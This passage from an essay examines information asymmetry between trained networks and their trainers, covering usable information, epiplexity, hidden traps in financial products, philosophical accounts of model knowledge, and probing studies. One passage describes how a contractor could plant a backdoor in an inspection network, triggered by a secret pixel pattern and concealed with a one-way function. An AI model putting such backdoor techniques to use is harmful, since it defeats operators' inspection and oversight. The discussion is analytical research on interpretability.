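The main reply to the argument from full access is that working out what follows from data can take a lot of computation. Suppose a safe opens to anyone who enters the two prime factors of 8051. Ann made the number by multiplying 83 by 97, while Bob has only the number. The number determines its factors, so by Shannon's measure neither of them has any uncertainty about the factors. But Ann can open the safe immediately, while Bob has to factor the number first.

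Bob can catch up by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, and he'll succeed on the 23rd, which is 83, but he couldn't do this with a much larger number. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, point out that anyone with a pen, paper and a few coin flips can make a 1,000-digit number by multiplying two smaller ones. They believe that no computer, leaving aside quantum computers, could then find the factors in any plausible time. This is an assumption, though much of modern cryptography depends on it.

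The argument from full access assumes that the firm knows everything that follows from its files. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience, and the clear-minded individual in Yildiz's model has it too. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that the amount of computation needed to work something out bears on what mathematical knowledge is and on the problem of logical omniscience.

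The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who doesn't realise that his move allows an easy checkmate. The player can see the whole board, so Schwarz considers his problem one of access, not ignorance. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by an access table, which lists the information available to it for each purpose. For example, someone may be able to access a word when understanding a sentence but not when solving a puzzle. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes such divided access from difficulty in processing a representation. A firm can have both problems, since the clerk and the electrician each know only some of the relevant facts, and the weights are all in one file but take work to interpret.

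### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces Shannon's measure of information with one that depends on the observer. It describes an observer by a set V of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule takes some data, or none, and returns a probability for every possible value of the unknown. The observer may also ignore the data.

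H_V(Q | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer applies his best rule to X. More exactly, it is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any rule in V achieves, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Q) is the same quantity without the data. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, a calculation can increase it.

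For example, suppose a weld is cracked exactly when its photograph shows only one of two shadows, left or right, and all four combinations are equally common. One observer can only add up weighted evidence and turn the total into a probability. Neither shadow alone changes the odds, so the best he can do is answer 50% every time. If someone gives him a third number, which is 1 when both shadows are present and 0 otherwise, he can compute left + right − 2 × both, which is 1 for every cracked weld and 0 for every sound one.

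| What the observer receives | Usable with any rule | Usable with weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| The two shadows | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The two shadows and the third number | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The data-processing inequality holds in the middle column but fails in the last. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, from which an ordinary reader can extract almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. They see a network's layers similarly, as calculations that make the relevant features of an image easier to use. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can also hold a lot of information about something in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

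Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse.

Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated from samples, with an error that typically shrinks as the square root of the sample size grows. A researcher can therefore test the idea by measuring how much usable information a given kind of observer gets from a given layer.

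A variant of the measure applies to single cases and can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as meaning that the model would do better by ignoring its input. For example, if half of all welds are cracked and the network assigns only a 10% probability of a crack to a weld that is cracked, the value for that weld is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits.

Under this definition alone, the firm can extract at least as much information from an input as the network can. The firm can run the network, so it can make any prediction the network can make from the same input. V for the firm therefore includes everything in V for the network.

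The definition doesn't count the work of finding a good rule, which is often the hard part. For Bob's number, the rule "answer 83 and 97" is very quick to apply, and it exists whether or not Bob can find it. Similarly, there may be a short calculation on a network's weights that would reveal its fault, but that nobody knows how to find.

### How computation can create information

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, criticise usable information because it limits the time an observer spends applying a rule but not the time spent finding it. Their alternative puts a single limit on both.

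They begin with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. The rules of chess and the learning procedure take up little space, and everything in AlphaZero's weights came from running one on the other. By Shannon's measure, then, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. A measure based on the length of programs gives the same verdict. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and for any function f,

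K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

so a short program can't turn a simple input into a complex output. If having information were only a matter of what follows from what, everyone who knew the rules of chess and had a description of AlphaZero's training would already have all of its skill. That seems a good reason to doubt that the argument from full access uses the right sense of "information".

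Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The second term, called time-bounded entropy, is how unpredictable the data remain. The length of the chosen program is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and measures how much structure the observer can find in the data with the computing time available. A long string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict the tosses better than guessing. A string that just repeats 01 is low in both.

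Computation can raise either quantity. Suppose a good random-number generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has only 256 bits of Shannon information, but a theorem of Finzi and colleagues implies that an observer with limited time would see nearly a million bits of noise. Like many of their results, the theorem relies on an assumption that cryptographers believe but have not proved.

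Finzi and colleagues showed the difference between noise and structure in an experiment with rows of 64 cells. Each cell was on or off, and a fixed rule updated it 48 times based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they were given more computing power, and this rule produced far more epiplexity than the other two, even though all three are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

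Limited computing power can even lead an observer to learn more information than there is in the process that generated the data. In another experiment with rule 54, models with enough computing power appeared to discover the simple method of applying the rule step by step, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Models with less computing power had to rely on a more complicated set of patterns, probably including how moving shapes behave when they collide.

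These results rebut the premise that applying a known function creates nothing new, if "new" means new to someone with limited computing power. They don't show that a firm lacks what its network has learned. The firm paid for the computing and owns the result. AlphaZero's developers could get a strong move in any position by running it, though they might not be able to say why the move was strong. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model contains, not how relevant that structure is to any particular task. A network can therefore contain a lot of structure without any information about its own faults.

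### Financial products with a planted fault

Arora and colleagues show how much a difference in computing ability can matter in a market. They study collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay out from a pool of loans. The simplest CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than a certain number of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

Suppose a seller has a million loans, each with a 50% chance of default, and divides them into 100 pools of 10,000. Defaults in a pool average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If a product backed by one pool fails when defaults exceed 5,150, its chance of failing is about 1 in 740. Now suppose 3,000 of the loans are lemons, which are certain to default. If the seller spreads them evenly, each product's chance of failing is still only about 1 in 290. If the seller puts 600 into each of five pools, those five products are almost certain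 to fail, although 94% of their loans are ordinary. The seller keeps whatever the loans yield beyond what the products pay, and so gains by concentrating the lemons.

In the model, loans come in classes, and the seller knows which classes are bad. Buyers know roughly how many are bad and can see which classes supply each product. A trap would show up as a group of products that draw unusually often on the same few classes. A buyer with unlimited computing could check every set of classes, but with 1,000 classes, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20. Better methods exist, but Arora and colleagues assume, in line with the algorithms known at the time, that none finds a well-hidden trap in feasible time.

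They measure the damage by how much the bad classes can lower what the products pay. Let N be the number of classes, M the number of products, D the number of loans in each product and n the expected number of bad classes. Selling the loans directly would have a cost of about n. With the simple CDOs, and leaving out constants, the cost is

n × N/(M√D) if buyers can rule out a trap, and

n × √(N/M) if they can't

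With 90,000 classes and 10,000 products of 10,000 loans each, the cost is 0.09n for buyers who can check the products and 3n for buyers who can't, so the products protect the first group and leave the second worse off. The gap is smaller for products that lose value gradually instead of all at once. When simple products are built from other such products, the cost can go from almost nothing to a large fraction of the loans' total value.

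The seller in this model is an informed party in the ordinary sense, and most of the harm depends on what he knows. He uses that knowledge to create traps, which the difficulty of the computation hides from buyers. If he assigned the loans at random, the bad ones would barely lower the products' total value, and Arora and colleagues calculate that the probability of a trap arising by chance is extremely close to zero. Buyers would be just as unable to search for traps, but there would be almost none to find.

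Some harm could remain if the seller knew nothing but buyers suspected otherwise. In an illustration by Arora and colleagues, a seller who needs cash loses about 6.2% of the loans' full value to the information problem if he sells them directly, 2.3% if he sells products that buyers can check, and 8.5% if buyers can't check them. An honest seller suffers as well, because he has no simple way to prove that there is no trap, and a seller who knew nothing would be in the same position.

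A trained network differs from a random pool of loans because training keeps whatever raises the score. Suppose the seller's software tries thousands of ways of dividing last year's loans into pools and keeps the most profitable. It will tend to concentrate the bad classes in a few pools, and the seller may never check which ones. The trap then exists without anyone being aware of it, but creating it still required a process that responded to which loans were bad. Training the weld network involved no such process, because the score did not depend on how the network behaved under white lamps.

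### A party or an unread record

Limits on computation therefore allow two parties with the same files to differ in what they can extract and act on. This doesn't establish that the network is one of those parties. Suppose Bob has a 1,000-digit number and, in his desk, a sealed envelope containing its factors. Bob can't compute the factors, but nobody would call the envelope better informed than him, because it does nothing with them. Similarly, a network is an unread record if its activations reveal a fault but that information doesn't affect its outputs.

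A network can be more than a record if its behaviour depends on the information. Suppose a firm trains a network on past repair jobs to decide which new jobs to bid for. One of the network's internal states comes to track a job's true cost better than any estimate the firm's staff can make from the same documents, and the network bids only when that state indicates a low cost. This meets the thin definition of private information, because customers face a bidder whose choices depend on something they can't work out, and training has favoured those choices because of their results.

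The firm is in a better position than the customers because it can show the network 10,000 invented jobs that differ in one detail at a time and record which ones the network bids for. A car buyer can't make copies of the owner and offer each a different price. Trainers can therefore probe whatever a network has that they lack in a way that nobody can probe a person's private information. Researchers have to determine separately, by experiment, whether a network can report facts about itself that outsiders can't infer.

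### Whether better tools would end the asymmetry

Interpretability research tries to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its outputs. Better tools could reduce the trainers' disadvantage without giving them any new data, just as a better method would help Bob factor 8051. If he notices that it equals 90² − 7², he can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

An asymmetry of this sort depends on the available methods and may be temporary. Better tools can remove it, but that doesn't show it was never real. A mechanic can likewise end the asymmetry between a car's owner and its buyer, even though the owner did have private information before the inspection. The asymmetry between a network and its trainers is easier to remove because the firm already has the network's weights, whereas a car's owner can refuse an inspection.

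Some problems can be found with existing tools. A few hundred photographs taken under white lamps would expose the weld network's fault. The firm could easily have afforded this test, but it had no reason to think of it.

Other problems might be impossible to uncover fully with any tool. A dishonest contractor could train the network to pass every weld whose photograph contains a secret pattern of 200 black or white pixels. There are about 10⁶⁰ such patterns, so the firm would never find the right one by trying them, though it might find it by examining the weights. The contractor could instead make the network check the pattern with a one-way function. The firm might then find the check and still be unable to work out which pattern passes it. Here the contractor knows the pattern, and it would be surprising if ordinary training produced such a check by accident.

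Even if the firm understood the weights perfectly, it could not learn from them what the factory's camera recorded this morning. It would need the photographs or a log of the activations.

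## Whether a network knows what it encodes

Nobody objects to saying that the owner of the used car knows his gearbox slips. A network can also respond to something that its trainers can't work out, but people disagree about what else it would need to count as knowing it. An invented case illustrates most of these disagreements.

A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, answers 1,000 geography questions and gets 200 wrong. For example, it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A researcher then trains a probe on the activations of one layer and finds an internal state, here called the error state, that is high for 180 of the 200 wrong answers, including "Sydney", and for 80 of the 800 right ones.

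Two different models fit this description. In the inert model, the error state affects nothing, so raising or lowering it by hand changes no output on any task the researcher tries. When the instructions allow the passing model to pass instead of answering, it passes on exactly the 260 questions for which the state is high, and it answers them if she lowers the state. Only 20 of its answers to the other 740 questions are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 2.7%. When the instructions rule out passing, both models answer "Sydney". Does either of them know that the answer is wrong?

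### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described a kind of knowledge between two extremes. At one, a program stores the statement that Paris is the capital of France in a database and looks it up when asked. At the other, a system's behaviour merely conforms to a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, shows that such conformity is not enough to identify the rule a system uses. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and one about pupil shape. She also cites an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because the horse photographs in its data had a watermark, much as the weld network relied on tint.

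For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written down anywhere in it but describes a structure that guides its behaviour. He sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
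- Causal systematicity: when several steps from input to output follow one pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism brings them all about. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" by the same route.
- Syntactic structure: inputs of the same kind share a physical property, such as an active unit, and this property engages the mechanism.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would lack causal systematicity because the answers would have no common mechanism. A researcher can test for one by changing a single component and seeing whether all the answers about the Eiffel Tower change or only one. This test also answers an objection that W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky's earlier account of tacit knowledge. Quine pointed out that many sets of rules fit the way a person speaks, and asked how anyone could tell which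 set guides the speaker.

Davies thought neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network's pattern of activity for a word depends on the words around it, so "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all.

Budding accepts this description but relaxes the condition. She argues that inputs only need to be close together for the same mechanism to deal with them. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings are close together because they get similar numbers. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed some of a language model's weights to make it treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Such changes mostly carried over to differently worded questions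 about the same fact and left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the related answers depended on a single component.

She calls this evidence preliminary. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact worked about as well elsewhere in the model as in the place where Meng and colleagues' method had located it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact, and it might override the old mechanism without changing it.

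Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word. The philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only keeps it away from the food, while the person can use the belief for many purposes, such as refusing the food, warning a friend or serving it to an enemy.

The inert model has no tacit knowledge of its errors, because the error state doesn't cause any outputs. In the passing model, the state causes all 260 passes. If the wrong answers also produce similar activations, and these trigger the state, the model meets Budding's conditions. One could then say that it tacitly knows a rule such as "pass when the answer is wrong", though, like Evans's rat, it has only one use for that knowledge.

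### Knowing how and having reasons

Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. A witty person can make good jokes without a recipe for them. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, recalls that when AI researchers in the 1970s asked experts for the rules behind their skills, the experts often couldn't give any. We usually check whether someone knows how to play chess by playing against them. By that test, networks know how to do many things, including translating, recognising speech and playing Go.

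Gillies contrasts knowledge-how with knowledge with a rationale, which fits a result into a wider theory that explains it and shows its limits. The ancient Greeks and Romans always saw day turn to night and back within 24 hours, but near the poles this fails for part of the year. Astronomy explains both why the pattern usually holds and why it fails there. A network generalises from examples, as the ancients did, and people can't make enough sense of its weights to connect its results with a theory. Gillies concludes that networks mostly provide only knowledge-how.

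Changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too few for a person to notice, can lead a network to classify it as a car. One could reasonably doubt that such a network even knows how to recognise elephants. Gillies replies that people make mistakes too, and that odd errors matter more in some jobs than in others. An editor will easily spot a bizarre mistake in a translation, but there may be no time to correct one made by a self-driving car.

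His argument about rationales has a gap, because a network could have a rationale that people can't read in its weights. People can also supply a rationale from outside. Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records, had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is a poor clue to who has it. They reached this explanation by thinking about the records, and the network needn't have contained anything like it.

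On Gillies's account, the passing model knows how to avoid most of the questions it would get wrong. The inert model has a fairly accurate internal record of its errors but lacks this skill. Nothing in the case suggests that either model has a rationale, such as the fact that Australia's parliament is in Canberra.

Piccinini and Hetherington hold that knowing that P is a form of knowing how. On their account, an agent must know how to represent the fact that P, ground the representation in that fact and use it to guide action when needed. They are writing about organisms with nervous systems. If their conditions also apply to networks, the passing model comes close to knowing that its answer is wrong, while the inert model falls short because it doesn't use what it represents.

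### Animal, instrumental and worldly knowledge

Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into animal knowledge, which is a direct response to the facts through perception or memory, and reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of how one came to know. Gillies quotes Jun Otsuka's view that deep networks already have some animal knowledge, but that it isn't clear whether they have or will acquire reflective knowledge.

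*From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, draws a different distinction, between instrumental and worldly knowledge. It grants language models instrumental knowledge, which they gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. Ordinary human knowledge is worldly, and the paper relates it to the structured world models that cognitive scientists study in people. A language model could acquire some degree of worldly knowledge if its instrumental knowledge came to include such structure.

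What raises the passing model's error state therefore matters. The model may contain a connected picture of Australia, in which Sydney is the largest city and Canberra has the parliament, or the state may just respond to the kind of sentence that people often correct. A researcher could test this by telling the model to suppose that Australia has made Sydney its capital, then asking the question again. If the model has a connected picture, the error state should fall. If the state stays high, it probably depends on the wording. The inert model's error state doesn't contribute to any of the words the model generates, so it hardly counts as even instrumental knowledge.

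A weakness of the distinction is that it doesn't specify how much structure is enough. A model could easily pass this test for Australia and fail it for Bolivia.

### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks such unevenness is typical of networks and tries to explain why the same network can seem to understand a subject when it succeeds and nothing when it fails.

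On his account, a system understands a property of something to the extent that it contains an adequate model of that thing, and the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples. Stable conventions, which he calls bridge principles, must connect the model to that thing. The system itself must also be able to derive claims about the property from the model.

A small network that learned modular addition illustrates the difference between memorising and understanding. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. By then, its scores for the possible answers had taken on a simple structure, consistent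 with a rule that depends only on the sum.

Freeborn also discusses a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but a probe could predict what was on each square from the network's activations, with an error rate of about 2%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe would detect a different board. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it used the board information it encoded.

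The requirement that the system itself derive the claims excludes the inert model. Freeborn writes that a probe trained afterwards may be evidence of information in a network, but isn't part of the system's competence unless it is built into the system people use. A firm could sell the inert model together with the probe and a line of code that replaces every flagged answer with "pass". This product would meet the requirement and behave exactly like the passing model, although none of the inert model's weights would have changed. Whether the system knows about its errors therefore depends on whether "the system" means the network or the product.

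Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often understand things, but mostly through many local regularities instead of a few general principles. He cites a study of arithmetic in language models by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the models had neither memorised the sums nor learned the true rules. If he is right, the error state could be reliable for capitals but useless for rivers, and a model could know when it is wrong about capitals but not when it is wrong about rivers.

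The hypothesis may be hard to refute, because researchers could call every success understanding and every failure a fracture. Freeborn's robustness test helps if they decide in advance which changes to a question shouldn't matter. For instance, rewording the question about Australia should leave the error state high. Freeborn also cautions that language models need separate treatment, because one has to ask first whether they understand language and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

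### Belief as a way of predicting

Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. Daniel Dennett's account of belief, set out in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is probably the easiest for a machine to satisfy. To take the intentional stance toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that the system has those beliefs if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

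No particular part of the system has to contain the belief. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but it wasn't written in any line of the code. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that believing something means having an inner representation of it, rather like a sentence in a language of thought, that plays the right part in reasoning and action.

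Ned Block objected to judging minds by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Freeborn uses Dennett's later idea of a real pattern, which can be described more briefly than by listing all the data and which supports predictions. This idea helps distinguish a lookup table from a system with a more compact internal structure, but it also makes internal workings relevant again.

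The inert model behaves just like something that believes Sydney is the capital, so on Dennett's view it does believe this. The passing model behaves more like someone who doubts the answer and gives it only when she has to. Fodor could agree about the inert model, because a representation with no effect on reasoning or action isn't a belief.

Dennett, Fodor and Davies would disagree about a third model that passes on the same 260 questions because of hundreds of unrelated cues, with no common error state. Dennett could credit this scattered model with the same doubt as the passing model, but Fodor would want to find an inner representation of the doubt, and Davies a common mechanism. Their disagreement corresponds to a testable difference between the models, since changing one state would stop all of the passing model's passes but only a few of the scattered model's. The scattered model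 would probably also do less well on unfamiliar questions, because many of its cues might be missing.

### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal state of a language model represents what the model believes. A state can meet these standards to different degrees, and none is enough by itself.

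The first is accuracy. The state should usually be correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The error state is correct for 900 of the 1,000 answers, since it is high for 180 wrong ones and low for 720 right ones. That is only 100 more than if it were always low.

Coherence requires the error state to treat logically related statements consistently. Suppose a researcher converts the state into a probability and gets a 90% chance that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. The chance that "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is false should then be 10%. If it is also 90%, the state may be responding to the mention of Sydney. Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work that probes trained on plain statements could do badly on negated ones.

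A state is uniform if it works the same way across subjects. A probe that detects errors about capitals should also detect errors about rivers or chemistry. If a researcher has to train a new probe for each subject, she may be finding a different clue each time.

Finally, the model has to use the state, which the passing model does and the inert model doesn't. If using a state required a model to always say what it believes, then by the same standard a liar would have no belief about the thing he lies about. So the passing model's answer of "Sydney" doesn't disqualify its error state.

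One objection is that people also fall short of these standards. Someone may hold inconsistent beliefs, or know a fact in an exam and forget it in the shop. Because the standards come in degrees, such failures would count against a belief without ruling it out. The case as described meets the standard of use in the passing model, but the description doesn't cover coherence or uniformity, so it is too early to call the error state a belief.

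### Two sceptical views

A sceptic can accept all the evidence about the error state and still object to saying that the network knows anything. Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023) that a bare language model estimates a conditional distribution, which is how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. If we ask who first walked on the Moon, we want to know something about the Moon, but the model estimates which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer both to our question and to the question of which words come next, so the two are easy to confuse.

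If enough people write that Sydney is Australia's capital, the model's output could be a good estimate of what people write but wrong about Australia. Similarly, the error state might track how often writers dispute a statement, rather than anything we would call a wrong answer.

This is a serious possibility, and a researcher could test it. Suppose every text in the training data gives an island's population as 12,000 and its area as 40 square kilometres, but repeats a misprint that puts its density at 30 people per square kilometre instead of 300. If the model answers "30" and the error state is high, the state is tracking more than disagreement among writers, since the texts all agree. If the error state is low, the sceptic's explanation is more plausible, although the model might also be bad at division.

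Describing training as density estimation doesn't settle whether a network knows what it encodes, because that description covers what the network estimates but not what information it uses to make the estimate. The Othello network was also trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and it came to use information about a board that was never part of its input.

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) supports a different doubt, that people use the word "representation" too loosely. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but nobody would say that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that many inner states that scientists call representations do no more than the pin does. The passing model's error state might be one of them, since it rises when an answer is wrong and causes the model to pass.

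The objection seems right about a state that does only this, but it weakens as the state does more. If the same state also led the model to correct itself, bet less on its answer and warn another program, all these actions would make sense for something that took its answer to be wrong. Describing the state as a link between one cause and one effect would leave out what the actions have in common.

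### Which disagreements change a prediction

The accounts give these answers to the question of whether each model knows, or at least believes, that "Sydney" is wrong:

| Account | Inert model | Passing model |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, as Budding defines it | No | It may tacitly know a narrow rule about when to pass |
| Knowledge-how, as Gillies uses it | No | It knows how to pass, without a rationale |
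| Yildirim and Paul | No | Instrumental knowledge, and worldly knowledge to an unknown degree |
| Freeborn | No, unless the product includes the probe | Yes, on subjects where the state tracks errors |
| Dennett | No, it believes Sydney is the capital | It doubts its answer |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | No, it fails the test of use | Undecided without tests of coherence and uniformity |
| Shanahan | No | No, if it is a bare language model |
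| Ramsey | No | No, if the state is only a trigger |

Under every account on the list, the inert model does not know that its answer is wrong. A successful probe is therefore never enough to establish knowledge. A short round of further training might still connect the inert model's error state to passing, probably with fewer examples than a model without such a state would need. This prediction is about what the model could easily learn, and it does not require attributing any knowledge to the model now.

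The answers for the passing model vary much more, but some differ only in wording. Budding and Ramsey could agree on every quiz result, including what happens when the researcher lowers the error state, even though one speaks of tacit knowledge and the other of a trigger. The passing model can meet the thin definition of private information whether or not it knows anything.

Even on the most generous account, "knows" may be too strong. Only 180 of the 260 answers with a high error state (69%) are wrong. If a person's doubts were right that often, we would say she suspected her answer was wrong, not that she knew it. On Dretske's account, which requires certainty, the state does not even carry the information that the answer is wrong.

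For prediction, the most important disagreement is over how many purposes the error state can serve. Suppose the evaluator stops offering the chance to pass and instead asks the model to stake between 1 and 10 points on each answer. If the error state only triggers passes, the model's stakes will be unrelated to its errors until someone trains it on the new task. If the state works more like a person's belief, the model will stake less on "Sydney" the first time it sees the new rules.

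## Experiments that compare what a model can tell with what outsiders can tell

The error state in the invented quiz was high for 180 of the model's 200 wrong answers, but an outsider might predict the errors just as well. Suppose a geography teacher who has never seen the model reads the 1,000 questions. She knows that people often mistake a country's largest city for its capital, so she marks the questions about countries such as Australia, Brazil and Turkey as likely errors. If she also catches 180 of the wrong answers, with 80 false alarms, the error state still carries information about the errors, but it gives the model no advantage over her.

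An experiment needs to compare the model with an outside observer. The result is evidence of an asymmetry only if the model's internal states or reports reveal some fact better than the observer can infer it from the same outside evidence. When researchers read the internal states with a probe, they also have to show that the probe's success comes from the states and not from what it learned during its own training.

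### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

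| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding the hidden layer raises accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Because the probe with that layer can also learn 93% of a set of meaningless tags, its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

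Random tags aren't always a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control tests only memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got about 74% of the random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

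A good control tests for shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when a researcher patches them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state comes from. The paper therefore compares these probes with others trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

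According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That concerns only the second of the four conditions, carrying information. A selective probe might still reveal only what the geography teacher could work out.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

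In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's internal states contain more information about which answer is right than the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

For each question, they collected plausible answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. They defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only output probabilities, such as the probability that the model produces the answer, or that it calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a probe. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks the answers better than every external score.

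One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Two candidates were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. Ranking the candidates by how likely the model was to produce them got three pairs right, because the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Asking the model to check each candidate got five right, and the probe got all eight.

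The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if the model hadn't produced it. The internal score did best for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate.

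Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it can't have just memorised who wrote which book. They also paired each correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question, so the probe had to tell answers apart rather than recognise easy questions.

This is good evidence that the models contain information that their outputs only partly use, but not that they contain information that people lack. The experimenters had the right answers from the start. The outsider in this comparison sees only the model's output probabilities, and anyone with a bus catalogue could beat both scores.

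Much apparent hidden knowledge may come down to a badly placed cut-off. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion gets a higher score than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

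The model's preference for "yes" over "no", which anyone can compute from the output probabilities, had an AUC of 0.89. The preference was stronger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but the model answered "yes" to both. Moving the cut-off by an amount fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output preference shrank to 0.008, so an outsider who could see the output probabilities would hardly need the internal states.

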